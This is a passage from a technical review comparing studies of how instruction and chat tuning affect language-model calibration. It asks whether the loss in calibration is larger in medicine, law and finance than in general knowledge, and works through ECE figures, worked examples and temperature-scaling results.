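confidence = (1 / n) × Σᵢ S(y, yᵢ)

They then score y against the reference answer in the same way. The model is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.7, for example, also score 0.7 on average against the reference. When S can only be 0 or 1, the confidence is ordinary sampling confidence for a randomly chosen answer.

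Using ten samples per question, Wang and Holmes found that tuning raised Llama's ECE much less than Tian and colleagues had reported, except on TruthfulQA. They conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of instruction tuning on calibration. Tuning often improved the calibration of Gemma 2 27B, which they also tested. On TriviaQA and SciQ, Gemma's answers seemed to vary about as much after tuning as before, but were more often right.

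Tuning made Llama's answers significantly more accurate only on TruthfulQA, but its calibration got worse there, probably because its confidence rose even more than its accuracy. This exception matters for professional use because TruthfulQA includes everyday questions about health, law and finance, although Wang and Holmes do not report results by topic.

### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Holmes attribute the difference to the measure. They say Tian and colleagues measured token probabilities, which depend on wording, while their own method depends only on meaning. If so, the two findings are compatible, since tuning could make a model's wording much more uniform without making it much surer of its answers.

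But Tian and colleagues probably grouped answers by meaning too. They call the Llama results "log probabilities", but they use the same term for GPT-3.5, whose probabilities they say they estimated from samples. They describe drawing ten samples and grouping them by equivalence, including for Llama 2. If they measured the base model the same way, the difference between measuring token probabilities and grouping answers by meaning can't explain why the two studies disagree.

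Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had different pretraining and post-training, and the calibration gap varied widely between developers and model families in the multiple-choice results. Tian and colleagues also describe ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so their figures may be on a slightly different scale.

The two studies choose the answer differently, but this should have little effect on the ECE. Suppose a calibrated model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and tuning makes it overconfident by changing these to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The ECE is then 0.20 if the researcher always takes the most common answer, and about 0.19 if the researcher takes an answer at random and measures how often other samples match it.

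The small number of samples could have made the calibration gap look smaller in both studies. Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated, and the true probability that another sample agrees with its answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If k of n further samples agree, the measured confidence is k/n, but such answers are right with an average probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

When all ten samples agree, for example, the measured confidence is 1 but the accuracy is only 11/12, or about 0.92. Averaged over all possible results, this calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045 with ten samples and 0.010 with fifty. A chat-tuned model that always gives the same answer has no such error. Using ten samples could hide up to about 0.045 of the gap, which matters when the measured gap is small.

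The two studies also disagree about stated confidence, though largely about which prompt to use. Wang and Holmes found that sampling usually gave chat-tuned models a lower ECE than stated confidence, with TruthfulQA again the exception. They asked for a single answer, then for its probability in a second prompt. This was one of the weaker methods in the earlier study, where GPT-3.5 had an ECE on SciQ of 0.340 with this method, 0.256 with ten samples and 0.065 with four guesses in one reply.

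The study by Tian and colleagues supports the claims that tuning harmed Llama 2's calibration and that, on factual questions, using a good prompt to ask a model for its confidence can work better than estimating confidence from ten samples. The study by Wang and Holmes shows that tuning can do much less harm to another model's calibration, but it does not show that earlier researchers measured Llama 2 incorrectly.

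### A larger set of model pairs

Nakkiran and colleagues tested far more models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They sampled 50 replies to each question in TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o) and two sets of maths problems.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, whether they replied with a word or phrase or in a full sentence. This was also true on SimpleQA, whose questions models often can't answer correctly. A model can still be calibrated on such questions as long as its guesses vary enough to reflect its uncertainty.

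Many chat-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Tuning therefore still harms calibration when answers are grouped by meaning, which is further reason to doubt that the measure explains the small loss in Llama 3.1.

Calibration did not improve with accuracy among the base models, and even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This differs from Anthropic's multiple-choice results, where larger base models were usually better calibrated.

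In the abstract of the version presented at a 2026 conference, Nakkiran and colleagues write that instruction-tuning procedures "systematically break this calibration". In their earlier abstract, they attributed miscalibration only to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. The newer claim goes further than the evidence, because their comparison of Mistral 7B versions found significant miscalibration only after DPO.

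### Predicting where base models are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each possible answer. It does not need to identify the right answer. For example, a model asked who succeeded Balfour as prime minister might be able to predict that it will name Campbell-Bannerman about 80% of the time, but a model given a long calculation usually can't predict the result it will reach.

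Nakkiran and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model in three styles of reply. They then trained a small add-on to each model to predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. Where the add-on's predictions were accurate, the base model tended to be well calibrated. This test doesn't need an answer key, so it could be useful in medicine or law, where paying experts to write one is expensive. So far the evidence covers 15 combinations of model and style on one set of maths problems.

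The theory also requires the questions to resemble the model's training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions involve misconceptions that many people repeat, and a base model can learn from text that repeats them to give a false answer with high confidence. There are popular misconceptions about medicine, law and finance too, so a base model might be well calibrated on questions that doctors write for each other and badly calibrated on questions from patients.

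The theory is more encouraging for ordinary professional questions. It implies that a base model can be calibrated in several fields at once if it can tell which field a question belongs to and predict its own answers there. Questions about drug doses or the hearsay rule are easy to recognise as medical or legal. So if the training data covered medicine and law well, the theory gives no reason to expect base models to be worse calibrated in them merely because they are specialised fields.

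Nakkiran and colleagues did not test reasoning models as a separate group. On worked maths problems, their base models were underconfident because the right answer was usually the most common one but far from unanimous. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 0.60. When this happens on most questions, accuracy is close to 100% but confidence is far lower.

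### Asking the question in different words

A chat-tuned model may repeatedly give the same answer to one wording of a question but a different answer to another wording. To test for this, Cox and colleagues compared the base Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew 12 answers to each question, using either one wording or several. The Balfour question, for example, might be reworded as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

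The researchers converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and used the spread of these numbers to estimate uncertainty. The table shows the AUROC, which measures how well this spread separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Wordings and answers per wording | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 12 answers | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
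| 3 wordings, 4 answers each | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 6 wordings, 2 answers each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

When each question had only one wording, the chat-tuned model was clearly worse than the base model at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Using six wordings roughly halved the difference on both question sets and hardly changed the base model's results. Repeated answers to one wording therefore seem not to show all of the chat-tuned model's uncertainty.

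Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking, so the scores don't show whether either model was overconfident. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes answers more alike.

They attribute the result to overfitting, meaning that tuning tied the model's answers too closely to particular wordings. They measured how much of the spread in answers came from changing the wording. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, the share was 38% for the chat-tuned model and 34% for the base model, compared with about 17% for a model that ignores wording. So the base model was also sensitive to wording, and tuning made it only somewhat more so.

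This loss of ranking seems to conflict with another result from Wang and Holmes, that setting aside the least certain answers worked about as well after tuning as before, or better. But their measure, like the one Tian and colleagues used, also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so a tuned model could match its base model's score by answering more questions correctly while ranking its answers less well. Llama 3.1 70B may also have lost less in tuning than the much smaller Llama 2 7B.

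### Medical calculations and other professional answers

In their comparison, Munjal and colleagues tested base models on professional questions without answer options. Besides maths problems, they used MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types, including risk scores, drug doses and dates. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one of 20 attempts was right, with no solved examples in the prompt.

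| Model | Base | Chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% |

The table leaves out two three-billion-parameter models because the paper reports almost identical scores for their base versions, which looks like a copying error.

The base version scored higher in four of these six pairs, but it was not necessarily more reliable. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any independent attempt would score about 88%, because it would solve that share of tasks at least once in 20 attempts. A model that is right every time on 60% of tasks and never on the rest would score 60%, although it would be far more useful to a doctor. Tuning that makes answers less varied can therefore lower this score without making a typical answer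 worse.

Munjal and colleagues also generated the two versions' attempts differently. They forced some variety in the base model's attempts by starting each with a different likely first token, then always chose the most likely next token. They used ordinary random sampling for the chat-tuned model. The share of the base model's attempts that agree is therefore not a sound estimate of its sampling confidence, so even the saved answers would not give a fair calibration gap.

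A calibration test would need ordinary samples from both the base and chat-tuned versions, and a record of how often the samples reach the same number. Including solved examples would make the test fairer to the base models. Such examples raised the base Qwen3 8B's score from 52% to 72% and Kimi K2's from 76% to 89%, but lowered the scores of some smaller models.

Results on clinical calculations could differ from those on trivia. If base models are underconfident on these calculations, as they were on maths problems, tuning that makes their answers agree more often could at first improve calibration. The calibration gap would be negative until confidence exceeded accuracy. This applies when confidence is measured by agreement among separate solutions, not by the probability of the final answer in a single solution.

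Professional answers can also be partly right. A lawyer's answer may reach the correct conclusion but cite the wrong rule, and a treatment plan may name the right drug at the wrong dose. Wang and Holmes's method can score such answers because its agreement score can take values between 0 and 1. They used it on translations from English into Tamil and Kurdish, scoring each translation by its similarity to a reference. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average ECE of 0.30, compared with about 0.1 or less for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All three are chat-tuned, but the same scoring could show whether tuning raises a model's confidence in a legal or medical answer above the score the answer deserves.

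## Whether the gap is larger in professional fields than in general knowledge

To test whether chat tuning harms calibration more in a professional field than in general knowledge, a researcher needs one model pair and one measure of confidence. Both models answer a professional question set and a general one, and the researcher compares the two calibration gaps:

extra harm = (C_prof − B_prof) − (C_gen − B_gen)

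where C is the chat-tuned model's expected calibration error (ECE) and B the base model's. For example, suppose the base model has an ECE of 0.05 on both sets, and the chat-tuned model has 0.20 on law and 0.15 on general knowledge. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the extra harm in law is 0.05. The prompt and the scoring have to stay the same throughout, because a change in either can move ECE by as much as that. The chat format alone added 0.05 to the ECE of the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

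### The available measurements

The table collects the main results by field. A dash marks a figure that the named study does not report.

| Questions | Model and study | Measure | Base ECE | Chat-tuned ECE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: part of MMLU | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Answer letters | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| General: MMLU | Average of six pairs (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | Answer letters, plain prompt | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
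| General: TriviaQA | Llama 2 70B (Tian and colleagues) | Sampling | – | 0.151 | 0.1–0.2, as Wang and Holmes put it |
| Medicine: MedMCQA | Llama 3 8B with iterative DPO (Luo and colleagues) | Answer letters | 0.095 | 0.233 | 0.139 |
| Medicine: MedMCQA | GPT-4o (Luo and colleagues) | Answer letters | – | 0.212 | – |
| Medicine: Spanish residency exam | Gemma-3-27B (Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues) | Option numbers | – | 0.234 | – |
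| Mostly law: professional MMLU subjects | Llama 3 8B with PPO (Leng and colleagues) | Stated confidence | – | 0.408 | – |
| Law: Multistate Bar Examination | GPT-3.5 (Bommarito and Katz) | – | – | – | – |
| Finance: FinQA | Qwen3-8B (Wang) | Sampling | – | at least 0.19 | – |
| Finance: CFA exams | GPT-5 (Patel and colleagues) | – | – | – | – |

Llama 3 8B on MedMCQA is the only professional row with all three figures, and Luo and colleagues do not report that pair's gap on MMLU. The MedMCQA gap of 0.139 is close to the average of 0.131 for the six pairs on MMLU, but those six gaps range from 0.02 to 0.32. The gap varies so much between models that comparing rows gives almost no evidence about whether it is larger in professional fields.

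Tulu 3 8B comes closest to having all the figures needed to compare the two gaps, although they come from two papers. Luo and colleagues measured its ECE as 0.200 on MMLU and 0.252 on MedMCQA. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.066 on MMLU for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the general gap is about 0.13. Neither paper tested that base model on MedMCQA, but substituting the older Llama 3 8B, which had an ECE of 0.095 on that benchmark, gives a medical gap of about 0.16.

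The extra harm in medicine would then be only about 0.02, less than half the difference between the chat-tuned model's two ECEs. It could even be negative, because the base model's MMLU figure probably comes from fewer than 300 questions and could be almost entirely noise. If the base model was perfectly calibrated on MMLU, the general gap would be 0.20, which is larger than the medical gap.

Two other chat-tuned models in the same study were also worse calibrated on MedMCQA than on MMLU. ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.198 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 0.202 to 0.266 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat. Their Brier scores rose by nearly the same amounts, 0.074 and 0.065, which suggests that, as with GPT-4o, their confidence stayed near 100% while their accuracy fell on the medical questions.

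### How difficulty changes the gap

For a model that is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula make no difference, and the formula reduces to

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

A chat-tuned model whose confidence does not fall on harder questions therefore has a higher ECE where it makes more errors. In the invented example below, the base model is perfectly calibrated, the chat-tuned model is always 93% confident, and, for simplicity, both are equally accurate.

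| Field | Accuracy of both models | Base ECE | Chat-tuned ECE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 90% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Law | 60% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The gap is eleven times as large in law as in medicine, although tuning taught the model nothing specific to law. Subtracting the base model's ECE does not remove the effect of difficulty, because a calibrated base model is less confident on hard questions, which keeps its ECE near zero. Kadavath and colleagues found roughly this in Anthropic's base models, whose calibration had no noticeable correlation with accuracy across the BIG Bench tasks.

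The largest set of results by subject for a chat-tuned model follows the same pattern. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to get models to withhold doubtful answers, tests GPT-4o mini on nine categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The researchers asked each question ten times, took the most common answer and the median stated confidence, and repeated this with five wordings of the prompt. The table shows averages across the five wordings. Its last column divides ECE by the error rate, which gives 1 for a model that is completely certain of every answer.

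| Category | Questions | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 717 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Economics | 844 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Psychology | 798 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Computer science | 410 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| History | 381 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Engineering | 969 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
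| Law | 1,101 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Across categories, the correlation between error rate and ECE is 0.98. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed between about 0.85 and 0.94 while its accuracy ranged from 39% to 81%. Law's ECE is three and a half times that of biology but no worse than that of engineering, which has almost the same error rate but little else in common with law. *I-CALM* suggests that calibration is worse in law and engineering because the subject matter has shifted. Difficulty is a simpler explanation, and it also fits the seven other categories.

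Economics, the subject nearest to finance, does not fit so well. The model made about as many errors there as in mathematics, but it was better calibrated, with an ECE only half as large. Each category has more than 800 questions, so the difference is too big to be chance. Subjects can therefore differ in ECE by 0.10 even at about the same accuracy.

The same test also recorded the probability of the chosen letter, which gave law a much lower ECE, between 0.23 and 0.26 with four of the five wordings. Those figures conflict with the Brier scores of about 0.55. If a model is right 39% of the time, its Brier score can exceed 0.39 × 0.61, or 0.24, by at most the average squared calibration error, which can't be larger than the ECE. A Brier score of 0.55 therefore requires an ECE of about 0.3 or more. The stated-confidence figures don't conflict in this way.

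The test of GPT-4o mini left out health and business, but Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, another released model, on all 14 MMLU-Pro categories. Sun gave the model a second attempt whenever its option probabilities indicated uncertainty, which happened on 98% of law questions, 42% of health questions and 25% of business questions. At face value, the model's option probabilities reflected the difficulty of the law questions.

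The first attempts are not reliable enough to support that. The model's first-pass accuracy in law was 16%, while the older and much smaller Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 40% in the results Sun quotes for comparison. The procedure probably missed many of the model's real answers, which would make the probabilities doubtful too.

Accuracy after the second attempt is more plausible, at 66% in law, 81% in health and 87% in business, compared with 84% over all categories. Only law is much harder than average. A model that was certain of every answer would be overconfident by 0.34 in law but by only 0.13 in business, less than its overall average of 0.16. Professional fields therefore differ too much to be treated as one category in this comparison. Calibration also varies within medicine, where GPT-4o's calibration error was more than twice as high on MedMCQA as on MedQA.

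### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

A fair comparison needs questions that are equally hard. One method is to group the questions by the base model's confidence, which is a reasonable guide to difficulty if the model is calibrated, and compare fields within each group. The researcher can then reweight the general questions to match the professional set's mix of easy and hard ones.

Suppose a chat-tuned model is overconfident by 0.05 on easy questions and by 0.30 on hard ones, in both law and general knowledge. If 80% of the general questions are easy but only 30% of the law questions are, its average overconfidence is 0.10 in general knowledge and 0.225 in law. Reweighting the general questions to match law's mix of easy and hard questions raises the general figure to 0.225, and the difference between the fields disappears. If the law figure had been 0.275, the remaining 0.05 would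 be a real difference between the fields.

Sorting questions by the chat-tuned model's confidence would not work, because the researcher wants to measure how tuning changed that confidence. Sorting by the base model's confidence may not group questions of equal difficulty. If the base model is overconfident in law, a law question in the 60% band is harder than a general question in the same band. The researcher should therefore check that the base model is equally accurate in both fields within each band.

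None of the studies that compare subjects has used answer-letter confidence to measure the calibration gap between a base model and its chat-tuned version. The MMLU-Pro results cover only chat-tuned models, and the earlier MMLU studies either did not test such a pair by subject or used another measure.

### Moving a threshold from one subject to another

Kumar and colleagues compare subjects directly using conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The researcher uses questions with known answers to find a threshold that the model's probability for the right option reaches on 90% of them. For a new question, the set contains every option that reaches this threshold. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer about 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated.

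Success within one subject is therefore not evidence of calibration. The average size of the sets is more informative. For the base LLaMA-13B, it was 2.4 of the four options in marketing, 3.4 in professional medicine, 3.5 in professional accounting and 3.7 in formal logic. The sets were generally larger in subjects where the model was less accurate, so its confidence fell as the questions got harder, as it should in a calibrated model.

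Kumar and colleagues also set the threshold on one subject and applied it to another. Between clinical knowledge, anatomy and high-school biology, the sets still contained the right answer fairly close to 90% of the time. With a threshold from high-school computer science, that share fell to about 83% in business ethics. But each of these last two subjects has only about 100 questions, which gives the share a standard error of roughly four points, so a few shortfalls of seven points would occur by chance among the 240 combinations the researchers compared.

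For this base model, a given probability meant roughly the same thing in several medical subjects. Running the same experiment on the chat-tuned version of a model would show whether tuning preserves this. If the tuned model's confidence no longer fell in hard subjects, a threshold set on an easy subject would exclude far too many right answers in law.

### One temperature for every field

Temperature scaling is a second test. If a temperature fitted on general questions also corrects a chat-tuned model's calibration in medicine and law, tuning has distorted its confidence in the same way in all three areas. One temperature can work even when the gaps differ in size. For example, if tuning multiplies a calibrated model's logits by 2.5, the gap is larger on hard questions than on easy ones, but a temperature of 2.5 removes it on both.

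The result is different if tuning makes the model equally confident on every question. The table compares the two ways tuning can harm calibration on four-option questions, assuming the probability not given to the model's chosen answer is split evenly among the other three options.

| Accuracy in the field | Confidence if tuning multiplies logits by 2.5 | Temperature needed | Confidence if always 0.93 | Temperature needed |
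|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.999 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.93 | about 2.5 |

In the second case, no single temperature works for both fields. The value that suits the harder field would lower confidence in the easier one to about 0.60, even though 90% of the answers there are right. If a temperature fails to transfer to law, tuning may have damaged calibration in law particularly, or the model's confidence may have stopped reflecting how hard a field is. Matching the questions by difficulty would help distinguish these explanations.

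The temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used worked on three general tasks, none devoted to medicine, law or finance. On MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each subject, so their good results do not show that one value would have been enough for all of them. They report only the calibration error after scaling, not the temperatures, so a reader can't tell whether professional law needed a higher value than marketing.

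Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) made that missing comparison in *Thermometer*. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they fitted one temperature to the other 56 and applied it to that subject. They also fitted a temperature to the subject's own labelled questions, to show the best that temperature scaling could do. They repeated this on 23 BIG Bench tasks and with a second instruction-tuned model, Google's FLAN-T5-XL. The table gives the average ECE, and its last column shows how much of the best possible improvement the shared temperature achieved.

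| Model and questions | Before scaling | Temperature from other subjects | Subject's own temperature | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 71% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, BIG Bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 77% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG Bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.043 | 48% |

On MMLU, using one temperature for all subjects achieved almost three quarters of the possible improvement, so much of the damage to calibration is common to all subjects. The rest varies by subject, and for Llama the difference between 0.119 and 0.062 is well outside the paper's error margins. Noise from subjects with few questions probably accounts for most of the 0.062, but it affects both figures.

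Shen and colleagues predicted part of this variation without labelled answers. They trained a small network to map the chat model's internal representation of each question to a temperature, then averaged the temperatures over each subject. This lowered Llama's ECE on MMLU to 0.078 and reduced the error in all 57 subjects, including the professional ones. The questions therefore contain information about how much correction a subject needs, but that information could concern either the topic or the difficulty. On BIG Bench, where the tasks differ more, the network did no better for Llama than a shared temperature.

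Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about professional fields. The 56 subjects used to fit each temperature included other professional subjects, so the temperature did not come from general questions alone. The averages could also hide poor calibration in a few fields. If ECE were 0.10 higher in each of the four subjects with "professional" in their names, the average over all 57 would rise by only 0.007. The paper uses professional law to illustrate its method but has no table of results by subject.

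Within medicine, a single temperature seems to be enough to recalibrate a chat-tuned model. Luo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which adjusts each option letter separately, and matrix scaling, in which each option's new score can depend on the scores of all the others. With labelled MedMCQA questions, these more flexible methods gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct ECEs of 0.039 and 0.038 respectively, compared with 0.036 for ordinary temperature scaling. Results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were similar. At least on that set, tuning had not distorted the scores of particular letters in a way that a single temperature missed.

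To finish the test, a researcher would fit a temperature to a chat-tuned model on general MMLU subjects, apply it unchanged to law, medicine and accounting, and measure the remaining difference between average confidence and accuracy. The base model should have a fitted temperature too, because it may not be calibrated in every field. If the fitted temperature in medicine were 1.3 for the base model and 3.0 for the chat-tuned model, tuning would have scaled up the logits by about 2.3. Comparing that factor between fields would be similar to comparing calibration gaps, but question difficulty would affect the result less.

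Fitting each temperature also requires enough labelled questions. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a temperature fitted to fewer than about 30 labelled questions did worse than the one their network predicted. Luo and colleagues had slightly fewer than that for a typical MMLU subject, so their temperatures would have varied between subjects even if the models needed the same correction in every subject.

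### Reasons to expect a larger, smaller or equal gap

The raw gap is probably larger in law, because law questions are hard and chat-tuned models do not lower their confidence enough. The raw gap is also the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a confident wrong answer is no less harmful to a legal client if the same model would be just as overconfident in engineering.

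Tuning could also harm calibration more in professional fields for a reason unrelated to question difficulty. People who compare responses for preference training can often spot a confident mistake about everyday life but may miss one about tax law. A reward model trained on their choices might then learn to penalise unjustified confidence only on familiar subjects. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high stated confidence, so a researcher could test this conjecture by measuring whether that bias is stronger on legal and medical prompts than on everyday ones.

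GPT-4 provides weak evidence that post-training harms calibration more in medicine. Post-training lowered its accuracy on nearly all the medical question sets but not its average score on OpenAI's exams. If its confidence rose equally on both, it would have become more overconfident in medicine. However, the model could write explanations only on OpenAI's exams, which may account for some of the difference.

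The gap could also be smaller in professional fields than in general knowledge. A model that makes few errors in a field has little room to be overconfident, and recent models do very well on some medical exams and on business questions. If a base model is already overconfident in a field, tuning has less room to make its calibration worse. Tuning could even improve calibration on financial calculations if base models are underconfident there, as they are on maths problems.

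The main argument for equal harm across fields is that the usual training methods, preference training and reinforcement learning, reward a response without regard to its subject and can push probability towards one answer in any field. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also has no special case for specialised fields. The shared temperatures support this view for most of the damage on multiple-choice questions, and the similarity between law and engineering in GPT-4o mini's stated confidence supports it too.

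Neither result rules out a modest difference. Llama 2 7B Chat's average ECE was almost 0.06 higher with one temperature shared across subjects than with a separate temperature for each, and ECE differed by 0.10 between economics and mathematics at nearly the same accuracy. A difference of that size in law or medicine would matter to users, and flawed questions could produce or hide part of it.
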